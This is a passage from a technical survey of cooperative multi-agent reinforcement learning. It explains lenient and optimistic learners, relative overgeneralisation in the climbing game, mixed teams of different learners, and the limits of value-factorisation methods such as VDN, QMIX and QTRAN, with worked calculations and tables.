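In their 2008 paper on the theory of leniency, Panait, Tuyls and Luke kept Wiegand's infinite populations but changed how an action earns its score. Each action meets N randomly chosen partners, and its score is the expected value of the best reward among the N. If v runs over the different rewards that action i can bring, the score is

uᵢ = Σᵥ v · [P(r ≤ v)ᴺ − P(r < v)ᴺ].

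The first term in the bracket is the probability that all N rewards are at most v. Subtracting the second term gives the probability that the highest reward is exactly v. With N = 1 the score is the ordinary average, and as N grows it approaches the maximum, so N measures how lenient the agent is.

In the climbing game, with N = 2 and a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the better of two rewards for action a is 11 with probability 5/9, 0 with probability 3/9 and −30 with probability 1/9. The score for a is therefore (55 − 30)/9, or about 2.78. The same calculation gives the other scores.

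| N | Agent 1's scores for a, b, c | Agent 2's scores for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33, −5.67, 1.67 | −6.33, −7.67, 3.67 |
| 2 | 2.78, 2.56, 2.78 | 2.78, 0.56, 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.63, 5.37, 3.52 | 6.63, 3.81, 5.52 |
| Unlimited | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 |

At N = 2, a and c tie for agent 1, but agent 2 still prefers c. Both agents prefer a from N = 3 onwards.

Leniency also makes coordination easier by reducing how often the partner must play *a* before *a* becomes an agent's best action. If the partner divides its other choices equally between *b* and *c*, an averaging agent needs its partner to play *a* more than 61 per cent of the time (agent 1) or 65 per cent (agent 2). The thresholds fall to 33 and 41 per cent at N = 2, about 29 per cent for both agents at N = 3, and 19 and 18 per cent at N = 5. These figures, and those for the climbing game in the rest of this subsection, do not come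 from the papers.

A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures from which learners end at that solution. Panait, Tuyls and Luke plotted these basins for two benchmark coordination games and found that lenient learners were more likely to converge to the best solution. They modelled both coevolution and Q-learning, and reported that the choice between them made very little difference compared with the level of lenience.

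Lenience is also less effective in the climbing game if it starts too late. If agent 2 has settled on *c* and explores with ε = 0.1, it plays *a* about 3 per cent of the time. Agent 1 would then need the best of 28 rewards, instead of three, to rank *a* first.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Panait, Tuyls and Luke proved that, for any tolerated probability of failure, a large enough N makes the coevolutionary model converge to the optimum. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* extends the proof from two populations to any number. It assumes a single best joint action, infinitely large populations, starting mixtures drawn uniformly at random, and tournament selection, which repeatedly draws a few candidates and copies the one with the highest score.

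For two populations, the proof runs as follows:

1. With probability at least 1 − ε, every action starts with a share above some positive number η.
2. An action that is not part of the best joint action can never score more than the second-highest reward in the table.
3. An action that is part of it meets its match at least once in N tries with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − η)ᴺ. As N grows, its score approaches the highest reward and eventually passes the second-highest.
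4. Selection then raises the share of that action in both populations. Matches become more frequent, so the action keeps its lead and its share approaches 1.

In the climbing game, the proof's lower bound on the score of a is 11 − 41(1 − η)ᴺ, which has to exceed 7. If a starts with a third of each population, N = 6 is enough. If it starts with 1 per cent, the bound exceeds 7 only when N is at least 232, and each extra partner requires another evaluation. *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) states the general result that these methods find the optimum "if properly set and if given enough resources".

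The computation required is a real obstacle. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* derives an algorithm directly from the theorem. With N = 8, this algorithm got stuck below the optimum on a 100-bit test problem. It succeeded only with a slower update rule, which the proof does not cover.

Random rewards are a more basic difficulty, because the model assumes that each joint action has a fixed reward. In the partly random climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of either 14 or 0. Against a random partner, agent 1 scores b at 3.61 and a at 2.78 when N = 2, and b at 7.51 and a at 6.63 when N = 3. Action b also scores higher than a at every larger N, because the highest reward for b is 14 and the highest for a is 11. At N = 1, agent 1 prefers c. No fixed level of lenience therefore makes agent 1 prefer action a in this game.

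### The first lenient Q-learner

The reinforcement learning algorithm that Panait, Sullivan and Luke proposed, lenient multiagent reinforcement learning (LMRL), gets round this by giving each action its own temperature. The temperature starts at 500 and falls by 0.5 per cent each time the agent plays that action. A reward at or above the action's current estimate always counts. A lower one counts with probability

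0.01 + 2.5^(−2T),

where T is the action's temperature. For roughly the first thousand plays of an action, then, the agent counts about one low reward in a hundred. It counts half of them after about 1,430 plays, and practically all of them by 2,000. (The paper's text calls the 0.01 a permanent chance of ignoring a low reward, but in the algorithm as written it is a permanent chance of counting one.)

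Panait and colleagues trace one run in the fully random climbing game. Both agents first come to value b at 14, its lucky reward, and play it often. This lowers b's temperature, so they start to count its low rewards, and its estimate falls towards the true average of 7. The agents then try their other actions. Action a still has a high temperature because they have rarely played it, so the penalties barely lower its estimate, while the rewards of 10 and 12 raise it. As both agents move to a, the penalties stop, and they end with an accurate estimate of its value. Separate temperatures matter here because the agents must be strict about b while they are still lenient about a.

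Over 10,000 runs of 7,500 rounds each, LMRL found the best joint action in 99.2 per cent of runs of the ordinary climbing game, 99.9 per cent of the partly random version and 93.5 per cent of the fully random one. It also found one of the two optima in every run of the penalty game with k = −10. The FMQ heuristic reached about 40 per cent in the fully random game, even after Panait and colleagues had searched for better settings. They had also tuned LMRL beforehand, so these results are for leniency with suitable parameters in four very small games.

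### LMRL2

Wei and Luke extended the method to games with many states. Their algorithm, LMRL2, stores a value Q(s, a) and a temperature T(s, a) for every action in every state. All temperatures start at 50. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It averages the temperatures of its actions in the current state. If the average is 2 or more, it chooses by Boltzmann exploration at that temperature. Below 2, it simply takes the action with the highest value.
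2. It computes the usual Q-learning target, r + γ maxᵤ Q(s′, u).
3. If the target is at least as high as Q(s, a), it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the target. If the target is lower, it ignores it with probability exp(−1/(θ T(s, a))) and otherwise makes the same correction.
4. It updates the temperature of the action it played.

The parameter θ sets how long leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the agent at first ignores 98 per cent of low targets. In a game with one state, this share falls to 50 per cent after about 710 plays of an action. The same fall takes about 1,170 plays with θ = 10 and about 3,920 with θ = 10 million.

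Games with many states need one more device. Agents usually pass through the early states far more often than the later ones, so the early states would cool before the agents had learned what the later states were worth. LMRL2 therefore passes some of the next state's temperature back:

T(s, a) ← 0.995 · [0.9 T(s, a) + 0.1 T̄(s′)],

where T̄(s′) is the average temperature in the next state. If an action has cooled to 10 but leads to a state at 40, its temperature rises to about 12.9, and the agent becomes more forgiving there again. The same rule can cool an action when the next state is colder, which seems undesirable. Yet when Wei and Luke allowed only warming, the number of successful runs in one game fell from 7,332 to 767 out of 10,000, and they found no conclusive explanation.

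LMRL2 also depends on its starting values. Wei and Luke normally set them to the lowest reward in the game, which the designer must know in advance. If they are too high, a lenient agent ignores nearly every update that would correct them and chooses almost at random until its temperature has fallen. In the climbing game, performance dropped quickly when the starting values rose above 10.

### Twelve games and two measures

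Wei and Luke compared LMRL2 with plain, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning, WoLF PHC, FMQ and SOoN ("Swing between Optimistic or Neutral") on twelve two-agent games, with both agents running the same algorithm. SOoN is related to FMQ but is meant for games with many states, and FMQ was used only on the one-state games. These were the penalty game and the three versions of the climbing game. The other eight games had several states.

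They counted two kinds of success over 10,000 runs per game and method. A policy is correct if the agents behave optimally when they follow it from the start. It is complete if they would also choose the right joint action in states they never reach by following it. The table gives selected results in per cent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for complete policies and the second for correct ones.

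| Game | LMRL2 | Plain | Distributed | Hysteretic | WoLF PHC | SOoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 99.99 | 16.6 | 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 100 |
| Partly random climbing game | 99.3 | 18.2 | 28.2 | 74.5 | 3.9 | 99.95 |
| Fully random climbing game | 90.2 | 17.6 | 38.7 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 87.2 |
| RO 1 | 93.7 / 100 | 33.5 / 33.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 19.4 / 22.8 | 98.8 / 100 |
| RO 2 | 99.99 / 100 | 0.02 / 5.1 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 99.0 / 100 | 0.02 / 5.1 | 99.2 / 100 |
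| RO 3 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 51.7 |
| Gradient 2 | 5.5 / 99.97 | 24.3 / 60.0 | 0 / 12.7 | 1.6 / 56.1 | 51.5 / 59.0 | 33.3 / 67.7 |

The three RO games produce relative overgeneralisation through the value of later states (RO 1), through immediate rewards and later states together (RO 2), and through random transitions (RO 3). In Gradient 2, the highest immediate rewards lead away from the best path, and all rewards are random.

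LMRL2 was in the statistically best group for correct policies in eleven of the twelve games, against eight for SOoN, the next best. For complete policies it was in the best group in eight games, against six for distributed Q-learning. (Wei and Luke write that it was the sole winner in RO 1 and the fully random climbing game, but by their own counts the first of these should be RO 3.)

Gradient 2 shows why both measures are useful. LMRL2 found the best path in nearly every run but learned the right actions for states off that path in only one run in 18. If a mistake took the agents off the path, they would often play badly.

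RO 3 is harder for a lenient learner than it appears from its rewards. If both agents choose a, they move to a good state half the time. If only one chooses a, they never do. If both choose c, they succeed 40 per cent of the time, and any other combination of b and c succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Since every action can lead to the good state, an agent that remembers only the best outcome cannot tell them apart. It has to take failures into account, but with a random partner c succeeds more often (23 per cent) than a (17 per cent). Leniency alone is therefore not enough in such a game, and even LMRL2 failed in more than a quarter of runs.

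Lenient learning is also slow. Wei and Luke ran the one-state games for 15,000 rounds and the others for 30,000 or 40,000, to give the slowest method time to finish. They acknowledge that this often helped LMRL2, whose temperatures need time to fall. They cared more about the final policy than about speed, but such long training may be impractical for a robot or a trading program whose mistakes while learning cause damage or lose money.

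### How much tuning leniency needs

Wei and Luke present LMRL2 as easy to tune because it ran on its default settings in three games and needed only one changed parameter in each of the others, while most of its rivals needed several changes. But the best value of θ ranged from 1 to 10 million. It was 10 million in the ordinary climbing game and 10 in the fully random version, although every joint action has the same average reward in both games in Wei and Luke's tables. A designer cannot tell which value to choose without knowing how noisy the task is. Panait, Sullivan and Luke had already listed choosing lenience automatically as an open problem.

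In two games, Wei and Luke changed a different parameter, which controls exploration. Boltzmann exploration hardly distinguishes between actions when all the rewards are small. To avoid this, they tried exploring according to the rank of the values instead of their size. This helped in some games, but in RO 3 it cut the success rate from 73 to 17 per cent.

The switch to purely greedy choice at a temperature of 2 also matters. In one run of the fully random climbing game without it, both agents rated action a highest after about 2,000 rounds. Penalties from further exploration then lowered that estimate, and by round 2,500 the agents were moving to (c, c). Wei and Luke call this "optimal policy destruction". It is the alter-exploration problem occurring when agents are no longer lenient but still explore. Ending exploration at the right moment prevents much of this damage but not all of it,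 because the two agents do not switch at the same time and a run of bad luck can still ruin the estimate of a.

Miscoordination was less of a problem. LMRL2 has no rule for breaking ties, yet it found an optimum of the penalty game in all 1,000 runs at each of six values of θ from 1 to 100,000. In a single run with θ = 10 million, the agents valued both optima at about 10 for roughly 6,500 rounds. Agent 1 then shifted to action a, and agent 2 followed about 250 rounds later.

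### Leniency with neural networks

Palmer, Tuyls and Bloembergen (2017), in *Lenient Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied leniency to deep Q-networks, which estimate values with a neural network. The network trains repeatedly on past experiences stored in a replay memory. When several agents learn at once, these experiences go out of date as the other agents change their behaviour. In the lenient version, decaying temperatures for states and actions determine how readily an experience may lower an estimate. The test tasks were grid worlds in which two agents had to carry an object together. When the reward for delivery was random, lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to reach the best policy.

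Palmer, Savani and Tuyls then set a harder test in their paper on negative update intervals, stretching the climbing game over many steps and giving the agents a large space of observations. Neither lenient nor hysteretic networks consistently learned near-optimal policies. The paper's alternative applies leniency to whole episodes. An agent discards any episode whose total reward falls outside an interval, and it widens the interval during training so that poorer episodes gradually enter the memory. Agents that learned this way moved consistently towards the best joint policy. In this task, an episode's total reward is a better guide than the reward for a single step because it shows whether the agents' overall choices fitted together. The evidence for both methods dates from the late 2010s and comes from small grid worlds built to produce these failures.

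## Whether forgiving learners work in mixed company

Most of the results come from teams in which every agent follows the same learning rule, and Lauer and Riedmiller's convergence proof depends on this. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Heterogeneous Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, called the assumption increasingly unrealistic because developers were losing control over which agents join a system and how those agents learn. A designer may have to decide whether one forgiving agent is worth having when its partners average their rewards as usual.

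### One optimist in the climbing game

(The reasoning and figures in this subsection do not come from the literature.) Suppose both agents in the climbing game begin by choosing at random. Agent 1 is an optimistic learner, so it prefers a once both agents have played a and received 11. Agent 2 is a plain Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1. Its estimates match its average payoffs against a random partner, which are −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c, so it settles on c. The pair then plays (a, c) and earns 0, whereas two cautious agents at (c, c) would earn 5.

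If agent 1 keeps playing a, agent 2 earns 11 from a, −30 from b and 0 from c. Agent 2's estimate of c soon falls to almost 0, but it must try a again to discover the 11. With ε = 0.1, it tries a about once every 30 rounds. Five tries raise its estimate of a from −6.33 to 0.77, above its estimate of c. This takes about 150 rounds on average, after which both agents prefer a.

Over those 150 rounds, the pair averages −0.63 per round, because agent 2 tries b as often as a, and losing 30 outweighs gaining 11. The pair would have averaged 4.67 if agent 1 had played c throughout, a difference of about 800 points in total. Once agent 2 has switched, the pair averages 9.27, or 4.6 more than at (c, c), and needs about another 170 rounds to make up the loss. A team with fewer than about 320 rounds to play would do better to stay at (c, c).

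Agent 2 switches only if agent 1 persists for long enough. Agent 1 need not play a every time, since a is agent 2's best reply once agent 1 plays it more than about 65 per cent of the time. But agent 1 has to keep this up until agent 2 has learned. A hysteretic learner with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 would finish random play with estimates of 6.67 for a and 4.76 for b. Against a partner that mostly plays c, its estimate for a would fall below its estimate for b after about 40 rounds, long before the 150 rounds that agent 2 needs.

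The same hysteretic learner could succeed with a partner that explored more. If agent 2 explored with ε = 0.3, it would need only about 50 rounds to switch. Agent 1 would also receive 11 more often, so its preference for a would last about 80 rounds. A partner that learned faster would also help. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the same starting estimates, agent 2 would switch after a single reward of 11, which takes about 30 rounds to occur at ε = 0.1.

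Agent 2's exploration method also matters, because Boltzmann exploration, unlike the ε-greedy rule, avoids actions with low estimates. Once c is worth about 0, a Boltzmann learner with the same estimates tries action a 19 per cent of the time at a temperature of 5, but only about once in 565 rounds at a temperature of 1. If agent 2 stops exploring altogether, it stays at c, because 0 is better than its estimate of −6.33 for a. If its partner is an optimist that never stops playing a, the pair then earns 0 indefinitely, which is worse than either (c, c) or (b, b).

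In Wei and Luke's game without penalties, one persistent optimist can succeed even if its partner never explores. After random play, agent 2 estimates the value of a at 3.33, b at 3.67 and c at 4.33. While agent 1, the optimist, keeps playing a, both b and c earn 0, and after four such rounds their estimates have fallen below 3.33. Agent 2 then plays a because it has the highest estimate, and receives 10.

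### Mixed pairs in experiments

Kapetanakis and Kudenko had reported a more encouraging result for their FMQ heuristic, which favours actions whose best reward recurs often. They found that one FMQ agent could bring one or more plain Q-learners to the best joint action in games that plain learners could not solve by themselves. They suggested that designers add such a "smart" agent to a system.

Sullivan, Panait and colleagues (2005), in *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?*, tested this advice on a wider range of partners. They paired plain Q-learning, FMQ, the lenient Q-learner LMRL and a lenient evolutionary algorithm in every combination. The evolutionary learner keeps a population of ten actions, tries each one five times per generation, and scores it by the average of its best K rewards. K rises from 1 to 5 over time, so the learner gradually becomes less lenient.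 Each pair played each game in 30 sets of 1,000 runs, with 7,500 rounds per run. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at the best joint action.

| Pair | Climbing game | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and plain | 46.3 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Plain and FMQ | 99.98 | 99.8 | 0.3 |
| Plain and LMRL | 46.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Plain and evolutionary | 91.4 | 21.9 | 23.1 |
| FMQ and FMQ | 99.99 | 99.98 | 14.2 |
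| FMQ and LMRL | 99.99 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| FMQ and evolutionary | 91.0 | 42.0 | 10.8 |
| LMRL and LMRL | 99.2 | 99.8 | 92.9 |
| LMRL and evolutionary | 91.3 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| Evolutionary and evolutionary | 83.7 | 30.4 | 19.7 |

In the penalty game with k = −10, every pair succeeded in more than 98 per cent of runs, so that game is little help in comparing them. Pairs of plain learners did much better here than in the later comparisons by Matignon and colleagues and by Wei and Luke, where they solved the ordinary climbing game in 16 or 17 per cent of runs. The figures therefore depend on the settings as well as the learning rules.

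FMQ brought the plain learner to the best joint action in nearly every run of two of the three climbing games, as Kapetanakis and Kudenko had claimed. In the fully random game, however, replacing one of two plain learners with an FMQ agent cut the success rate from 46 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Wei and Luke summarise the study too broadly when they say that FMQ and lenient learners had difficulty reaching the optimum with partners that used entirely different algorithms.

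Sullivan and colleagues left open why FMQ suits some partners and not others. A calculation from their payoff tables suggests one reason, though nobody has tested it. In the ordinary climbing game, with FMQ's weight at 10 and a random partner, agent 1 scores *a* at 30.3, *b* at 17.7 and *c* at 18.3. These gaps are large enough that even at a temperature of 20, an FMQ agent plays *a* 48 per cent of the time, while a plain partner still tries *a* 28 per cent of the time. The FMQ agent thus commits to *a* while its partner is still exploring enough to learn that *a* has become worthwhile.

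In the fully random game, the highest reward for a is 12, and the agents receive it only half the time even when both play a. The same formula now gives scores of 13.7 for a, 17.7 for b and 18.3 for c. An FMQ agent therefore moves away from a at first, and its plain partner adapts to that.

LMRL did not help the plain learner in any of the three climbing games. In the ordinary game, the pair was often drawn to (c, c). Sullivan and colleagues plotted one run of the partly random game, in which (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0. The plain learner soon had low estimates for a and b and preferred c for the rest of the run. LMRL began with high estimates for a and especially b, but eventually settled on c as well. Its early optimism about b probably made things worse, because the plain learner receives −30 if it tries a while LMRL plays b. An optimistic learner can lead its partner to the best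 joint action only if it persists with the right action.

These results cover two agents with three actions each and one group of settings per algorithm, so better settings for mixed pairs may exist. Sullivan and colleagues still recommend giving all agents the same algorithm when the designer can choose.

### Leading a partner that observes

Where the designer has no such choice, the problem is ad hoc teamwork, in which agents with the same goal must cooperate without having prepared together. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set this as a challenge for the field and proposed a test. An evaluator draws a competent team from a pool of agents, replaces one member at random with the candidate, and scores the candidate by the team's performance over many such draws. Researchers have mostly measured forgiving learners by their success among copies of themselves,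 which would count for little in this test.

*Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) works out how one agent can lead another to the best joint action. The leader knows the payoff table and its partner's decision rule. The partner plays the best reply to the leader's last few actions. The leader accepts lower rewards for a while to change what the partner expects. The loss from a sequence of actions is the total by which its rewards fall short of the maximum.

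The climbing game shows how much it matters that the partner observes the leader. These calculations apply Stone and colleagues' model to a game they did not use. Suppose agent 2 replies to agent 1's last ten actions and the pair has settled on (c, c). If agent 1 switches to a, agent 2 follows after four rounds, because a then yields 4 × 11 = 44 against those ten actions and c yields 6 × 5 = 30. The pair earns 0 in those four rounds, 20 points less than at (c, c), and makes up the difference in the next four. In the earlier example, an independent learner needed about 150 rounds because it had to discover the value of a by trying it, whereas a partner that knows the payoffs and sees agent 1's choices can calculate it.

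The direct route does not always have the lowest cost. In a three-action example by Stone and colleagues, the leader reduces the cost from 55 to 52 by moving through an intermediate action, if the partner remembers only the last action. An indirect route also has a lower cost in the climbing game if the pair starts at (b, b). When agent 1 switches straight to a, the pair earns −30 once and 0 seven times before agent 2 follows, for a total cost of 118. If agent 1 first plays c six times and then a four times, agent 2 moves to c before agent 1 tries a, so the pair avoids the −30 penalty and the cost falls to 90.

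Stone and colleagues also let the partner choose at random with probability ε. As ε grows, the leader should choose an action that does well against all the partner's actions instead of aiming for the single best cell. In the climbing game, leading agent 2 to a gives a higher average reward than holding it at c only if ε is below about 0.43.

None of this works with a partner that does not adapt. If agent 2 always plays c, agent 1 earns 0 from a and could earn 6 from b. An optimist cannot tell this from its value table, which still lists a at 11 because a earned that once. The best rule therefore depends on which partners the agent is likely to meet. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, make this explicit by including the class of opponents as a parameter in their standard for a good learner.

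### Partners with other interests

Ad hoc teamwork still assumes that all agents share a goal, and so does forgiveness. In a common-payoff game, a partner whose action brings a low reward receives the same low reward, so it has no reason to keep choosing that action once it has learned better. If the agents' rewards differ, the partner may benefit from an action that gives the forgiving learner a low reward.

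The following game, which does not come from the literature, gives agent 2 a reason to cheat. Each cell lists agent 1's reward first.

| | Agent 2 delivers | Agent 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 joins** | 10, 4 | −5, 8 |
| **Agent 1 stays out** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Suppose agent 2 delivers until agent 1 values joining at 10, then always cheats. A plain learner with a learning rate of 0.1 stops joining after eight rounds of cheating. A hysteretic learner that lowers its estimates at a rate of 0.01 stops after 76. LMRL, with the temperature schedule given earlier and a learning rate of 0.05, would keep joining for more than 1,000 rounds. An optimistic learner never stops, because its estimate stays at 10 however often it loses 5.

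Agent 2 can do better still by delivering occasionally. To keep a plain learner's average above the 2 it gets from staying out, agent 2 must deliver about 47 per cent of the time. For the hysteretic learner, roughly 8 per cent is enough, although agent 1 then loses 3.8 per round on average. The optimist needs to receive 10 only once. The more an agent discounts bad outcomes, the less often its partner has to deliver to keep it in a losing arrangement. This matters for the separately owned systems discussed later.

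Leading a partner also works when the players' interests are opposed. Stone and Littman, in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, give an example from a US auction of radio spectrum. Bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million and competing with bidder B for licence 63. B then bids $1.1 million for licence 37 and $13,000,037 for licence 63, using the last two digits to refer to licence 37. B is threatening to make licence 37 more expensive unless A gives up licence 63. Like the leader in a cooperative game, B acts to change what the other player expects, but here B gains at A's expense.

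Wei and Luke describe Minimax-Q, which protects an agent by choosing actions as if the other agent were trying to minimise its reward. In the cheating game, it would stay out. In the climbing game, though, it would choose c, whose worst reward is 0, and so could not earn 11 even with a willing partner. Friend-or-Foe Q-learning uses ordinary Q-learning with agents it takes to be friends and Minimax-Q with those it takes to be opponents, so it would also choose c with a teammate it wrongly classed as an opponent. CMLeS aims for an equilibrium when all agents use it and for a nearly optimal reply to opponents with limited memory. With any other agent, it plays much like Minimax-Q. Minimax-Q needs to observe the other agent's actions, which an independent learner cannot do.

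## Whether shared information removes the problem

Independent learners cannot see what their partners do. Claus and Boutilier tried letting learners observe their partners' actions in 1998, and it made surprisingly little difference to relative overgeneralisation.

### Joint-action learners average too

Their comparison used a game in which two agents earn 10 for matching actions and nothing otherwise. Over 100 trials, joint-action learners did only "somewhat better" than independent learners after the same number of rounds. This game has no inferior equilibrium, so it shows only how quickly agents settle on the same action. In the penalty game, which does have one, larger penalties hurt joint-action learners in the same general way as independent learners.

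Suppose a joint-action learner in the climbing game has the full payoff table, and its partner still chooses at random. The learner values a at −6.33, the same value an independent learner reaches. These calculations are not from the paper. Although the table lists a reward of 11 for (a, a), the learner plays c because it weights each joint action's reward by how often its partner currently plays the matching action. The failure therefore comes more from averaging over the partner's behaviour than from not observing it.

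Observing the partner can even slow an agent down, because beliefs based on a long record change slowly. Suppose agent 1 has played c 200 times and then switches to b permanently. Agent 2 does better with b than with c only if it expects agent 1 to play b with probability above 5/6, so it must watch agent 1 play b more than 1,000 times before it switches too. In early experiments, Claus and Boutilier found it useful to base beliefs only on recent actions.

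The extra information becomes useful once agents stop relying on the average alone. Claus and Boutilier tried scoring each action by the best joint value it could lead to. This did badly in the penalty game with k = −10, because a and c both score 10 and the agents had no way to agree on one. Two milder rules always reached an optimal equilibrium. One multiplies the best value by the estimated probability that the partner will play the matching action, and the other takes the midpoint between the best value and the expected value. But the midpoint, which gives the best value a weight of 50 per cent, would not be enough at the start of the climbing game. Against a random partner, agent 1 prefers a only if that weight is above 57 per cent, and agent 2 only if it is above 67 per cent.

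A joint-action learner also has an advantage over the optimistic learners described earlier, because it can assume that its partner will choose well and still average out chance variation in the rewards. In the partly random climbing game, a chance reward of 14 for (b, b) misleads the optimistic learners. A joint-action learner can average the rewards for (b, b) separately, get 7, and compare that with the 11 for (a, a).

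### Training together and acting apart

Most recent methods share information only during training. In centralised training with decentralised execution, a central program has access to the full state and every agent's observations and actions while the agents learn, usually in a simulator. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. Centralised training does not by itself prevent relative overgeneralisation, since MADDPG uses it and still failed in the two-peak test by Wei and colleagues.

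A central program could in principle store a value for every joint action and pick the highest, but eight agents with six actions each have more than a million joint actions (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019, *Deep Coordination Graphs*). Each agent must also find its part of the best joint action separately when it acts. Many methods therefore use value factorisation, which builds the joint value from one value function per agent. This works only if the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action, a condition that *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls Individual-Global-Max.

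The simplest factorisation, value-decomposition networks (VDN), adds the individual values:

Q(a₁, a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂).

Son and colleagues tested it on this common-payoff game:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the training data contain all nine joint actions equally often, and the program chooses the individual values that minimise the squared error. The best-fitting sum for each cell is then its row average plus its column average minus the average of the whole table. Row a averages −5.33, rows b and c average −4, and the columns are the same. The whole table averages −4.44. The fit therefore gives

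(a, a): −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22

(b, b): −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56.

The cells (b, c), (c, b) and (c, c) also have fitted values of −3.56, and the remaining four have −4.89. The joint action worth 8 thus has the lowest fitted value. Each agent chooses b or c, and the team earns 0.

A sum ranks each agent's actions by their row or column averages, which are the same averages that mislead an independent learner. The central program had data on every joint action and its reward, but a sum cannot represent that a is good only when the other agent also plays a. When Son and colleagues trained VDN networks on this game for 20,000 steps of random play, the result was close to this calculation. The networks gave (a, a) a value of −5.42 and gave their highest value, −3.02, to a cell with zero reward.

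### Why a more flexible mixture has the same limit

QMIX, a widely used successor, replaces the sum with a learned function of the individual values. This function may take almost any shape, but it must be monotonic, meaning that the joint value never falls when an agent's individual value rises:

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

QMIX's monotonicity condition lets each agent maximise its own value and still find the highest joint value, but it also requires an agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its partner does. In the game above, agent 1 should prefer a to b if agent 2 plays a (8 against −12), but b to a if agent 2 plays b (0 against −12). No monotonic function can represent both preferences. When Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this game, the networks valued all five joint actions involving a at −8.08 and the other four at about 0, so the agents again missed the joint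 action worth 8.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, argue that this failure would remain with unlimited data and computing power. They say the monotonic table with the smallest squared error has −12 in every cell involving a and 0 in the rest. That is incorrect for this game. (The calculations in the rest of this subsection do not come from the papers.) Their table has a squared error of 400, all from the best cell. A table with 8 in the best cell and −6 in the other eight is also monotonic, has an error of 288, and leads both agents to choose a. The trained networks came close to a third table, which has −8 in the five cells involving a, 0 in the rest, and an error of 320. This third table is the best fit if a ranks last for both agents, so training seems to have stopped at a local optimum.

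The general argument still holds, as a game from Zhu and colleagues shows. The game has the same layout but pays 3 for (a, a) and −6 if only one agent plays a. A monotonic table that ranks a first fits best with −3 in the other eight cells, for a squared error of 72. One that ranks a last fits best with −4.2 in the five cells involving a and 0 in the rest, for an error of 64.8. Even the best-fitting monotonic table therefore leads the agents away from the best joint action.

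For games with this layout, a sum fitted to uniform data identifies the best cell only if the reward there is larger than the penalty. A monotonic fit does so only if the reward is more than about 58 per cent of the penalty. QMIX can therefore identify the best cell under harsher penalties than VDN can, at least if training finds the best fit, but it still fails when the penalty is large enough.

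### Giving the best joint action more weight

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic function but weights the errors differently. In the idealised version, errors on the best joint action have a weight of 1 and all others have a smaller weight w. In the game with payoffs of 3 or −6, w = 0.5 is small enough for the fit to select the best joint action. The error of the table that ranks a first falls to 36, while the table that ranks a last now has an error of 54, because its underestimate of the best cell keeps its full weight. Rashid and colleagues proved that, for any joint values, a small enough w makes the fit select the best joint action.

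Giving the best joint action more weight requires finding it first, which takes the search that factorisation is meant to avoid. Rashid and colleagues therefore also proposed an optimistic weighting, which gives full weight to joint actions that the current fit underestimates and a smaller weight w to the rest. This resembles hysteretic learning, but weighted QMIX also trains a second, unrestricted network on whole joint actions and fits the monotonic function to that network's values. The proofs assume exact values and an exact fit over all joint actions, which neural networks do not provide.

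QTRAN also trains a separate joint network, but it still sums the individual values. The sum must equal the true joint value only at the joint action the agents would choose. For every other joint action, it may be too high but not too low. If the agents see only part of the state, a correction term makes up for the missing information. In the first game above, the trained agents valued a at 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to the correct 8. For agent 1 playing a and agent 2 playing b, the sum was 6.13, although the true reward is −12. This error of about 18 does no harm, since 6.13 is still below 8 and neither agent has a reason to leave a.

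Son and colleagues say that QTRAN can factorise any factorisable task. Amato is more cautious, because the proofs show that QTRAN's solutions satisfy the Individual-Global-Max condition, but not that QTRAN can represent every function that satisfies it.

QPLEX, published in 2021, removes the restriction. It separates the value of a situation from the advantage of each action, which according to Shi and Liu lets it represent any joint value function. Yet it failed on several of the tasks below. A network that can represent the right values may still not learn them if the agents rarely try the best joint action.

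### Sharing information when the agents act

Coordination graphs also let agents exchange information when they choose their actions. Each agent is a point in the graph, and each line between two agents carries a payoff table for their pair of actions. The joint value is the average of the individual values plus the average of the pairwise payoffs. To find a good joint action, each agent repeatedly sends its neighbours messages with the amount the rest of the graph can contribute for each action the neighbour might take. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and if each agent has six actions, each pair has 36 payoffs. The graph therefore needs about 1,000 pairwise payoffs in a given situation instead of over a million joint values. Böhmer and colleagues use one neural network to compute all the pairwise payoffs.

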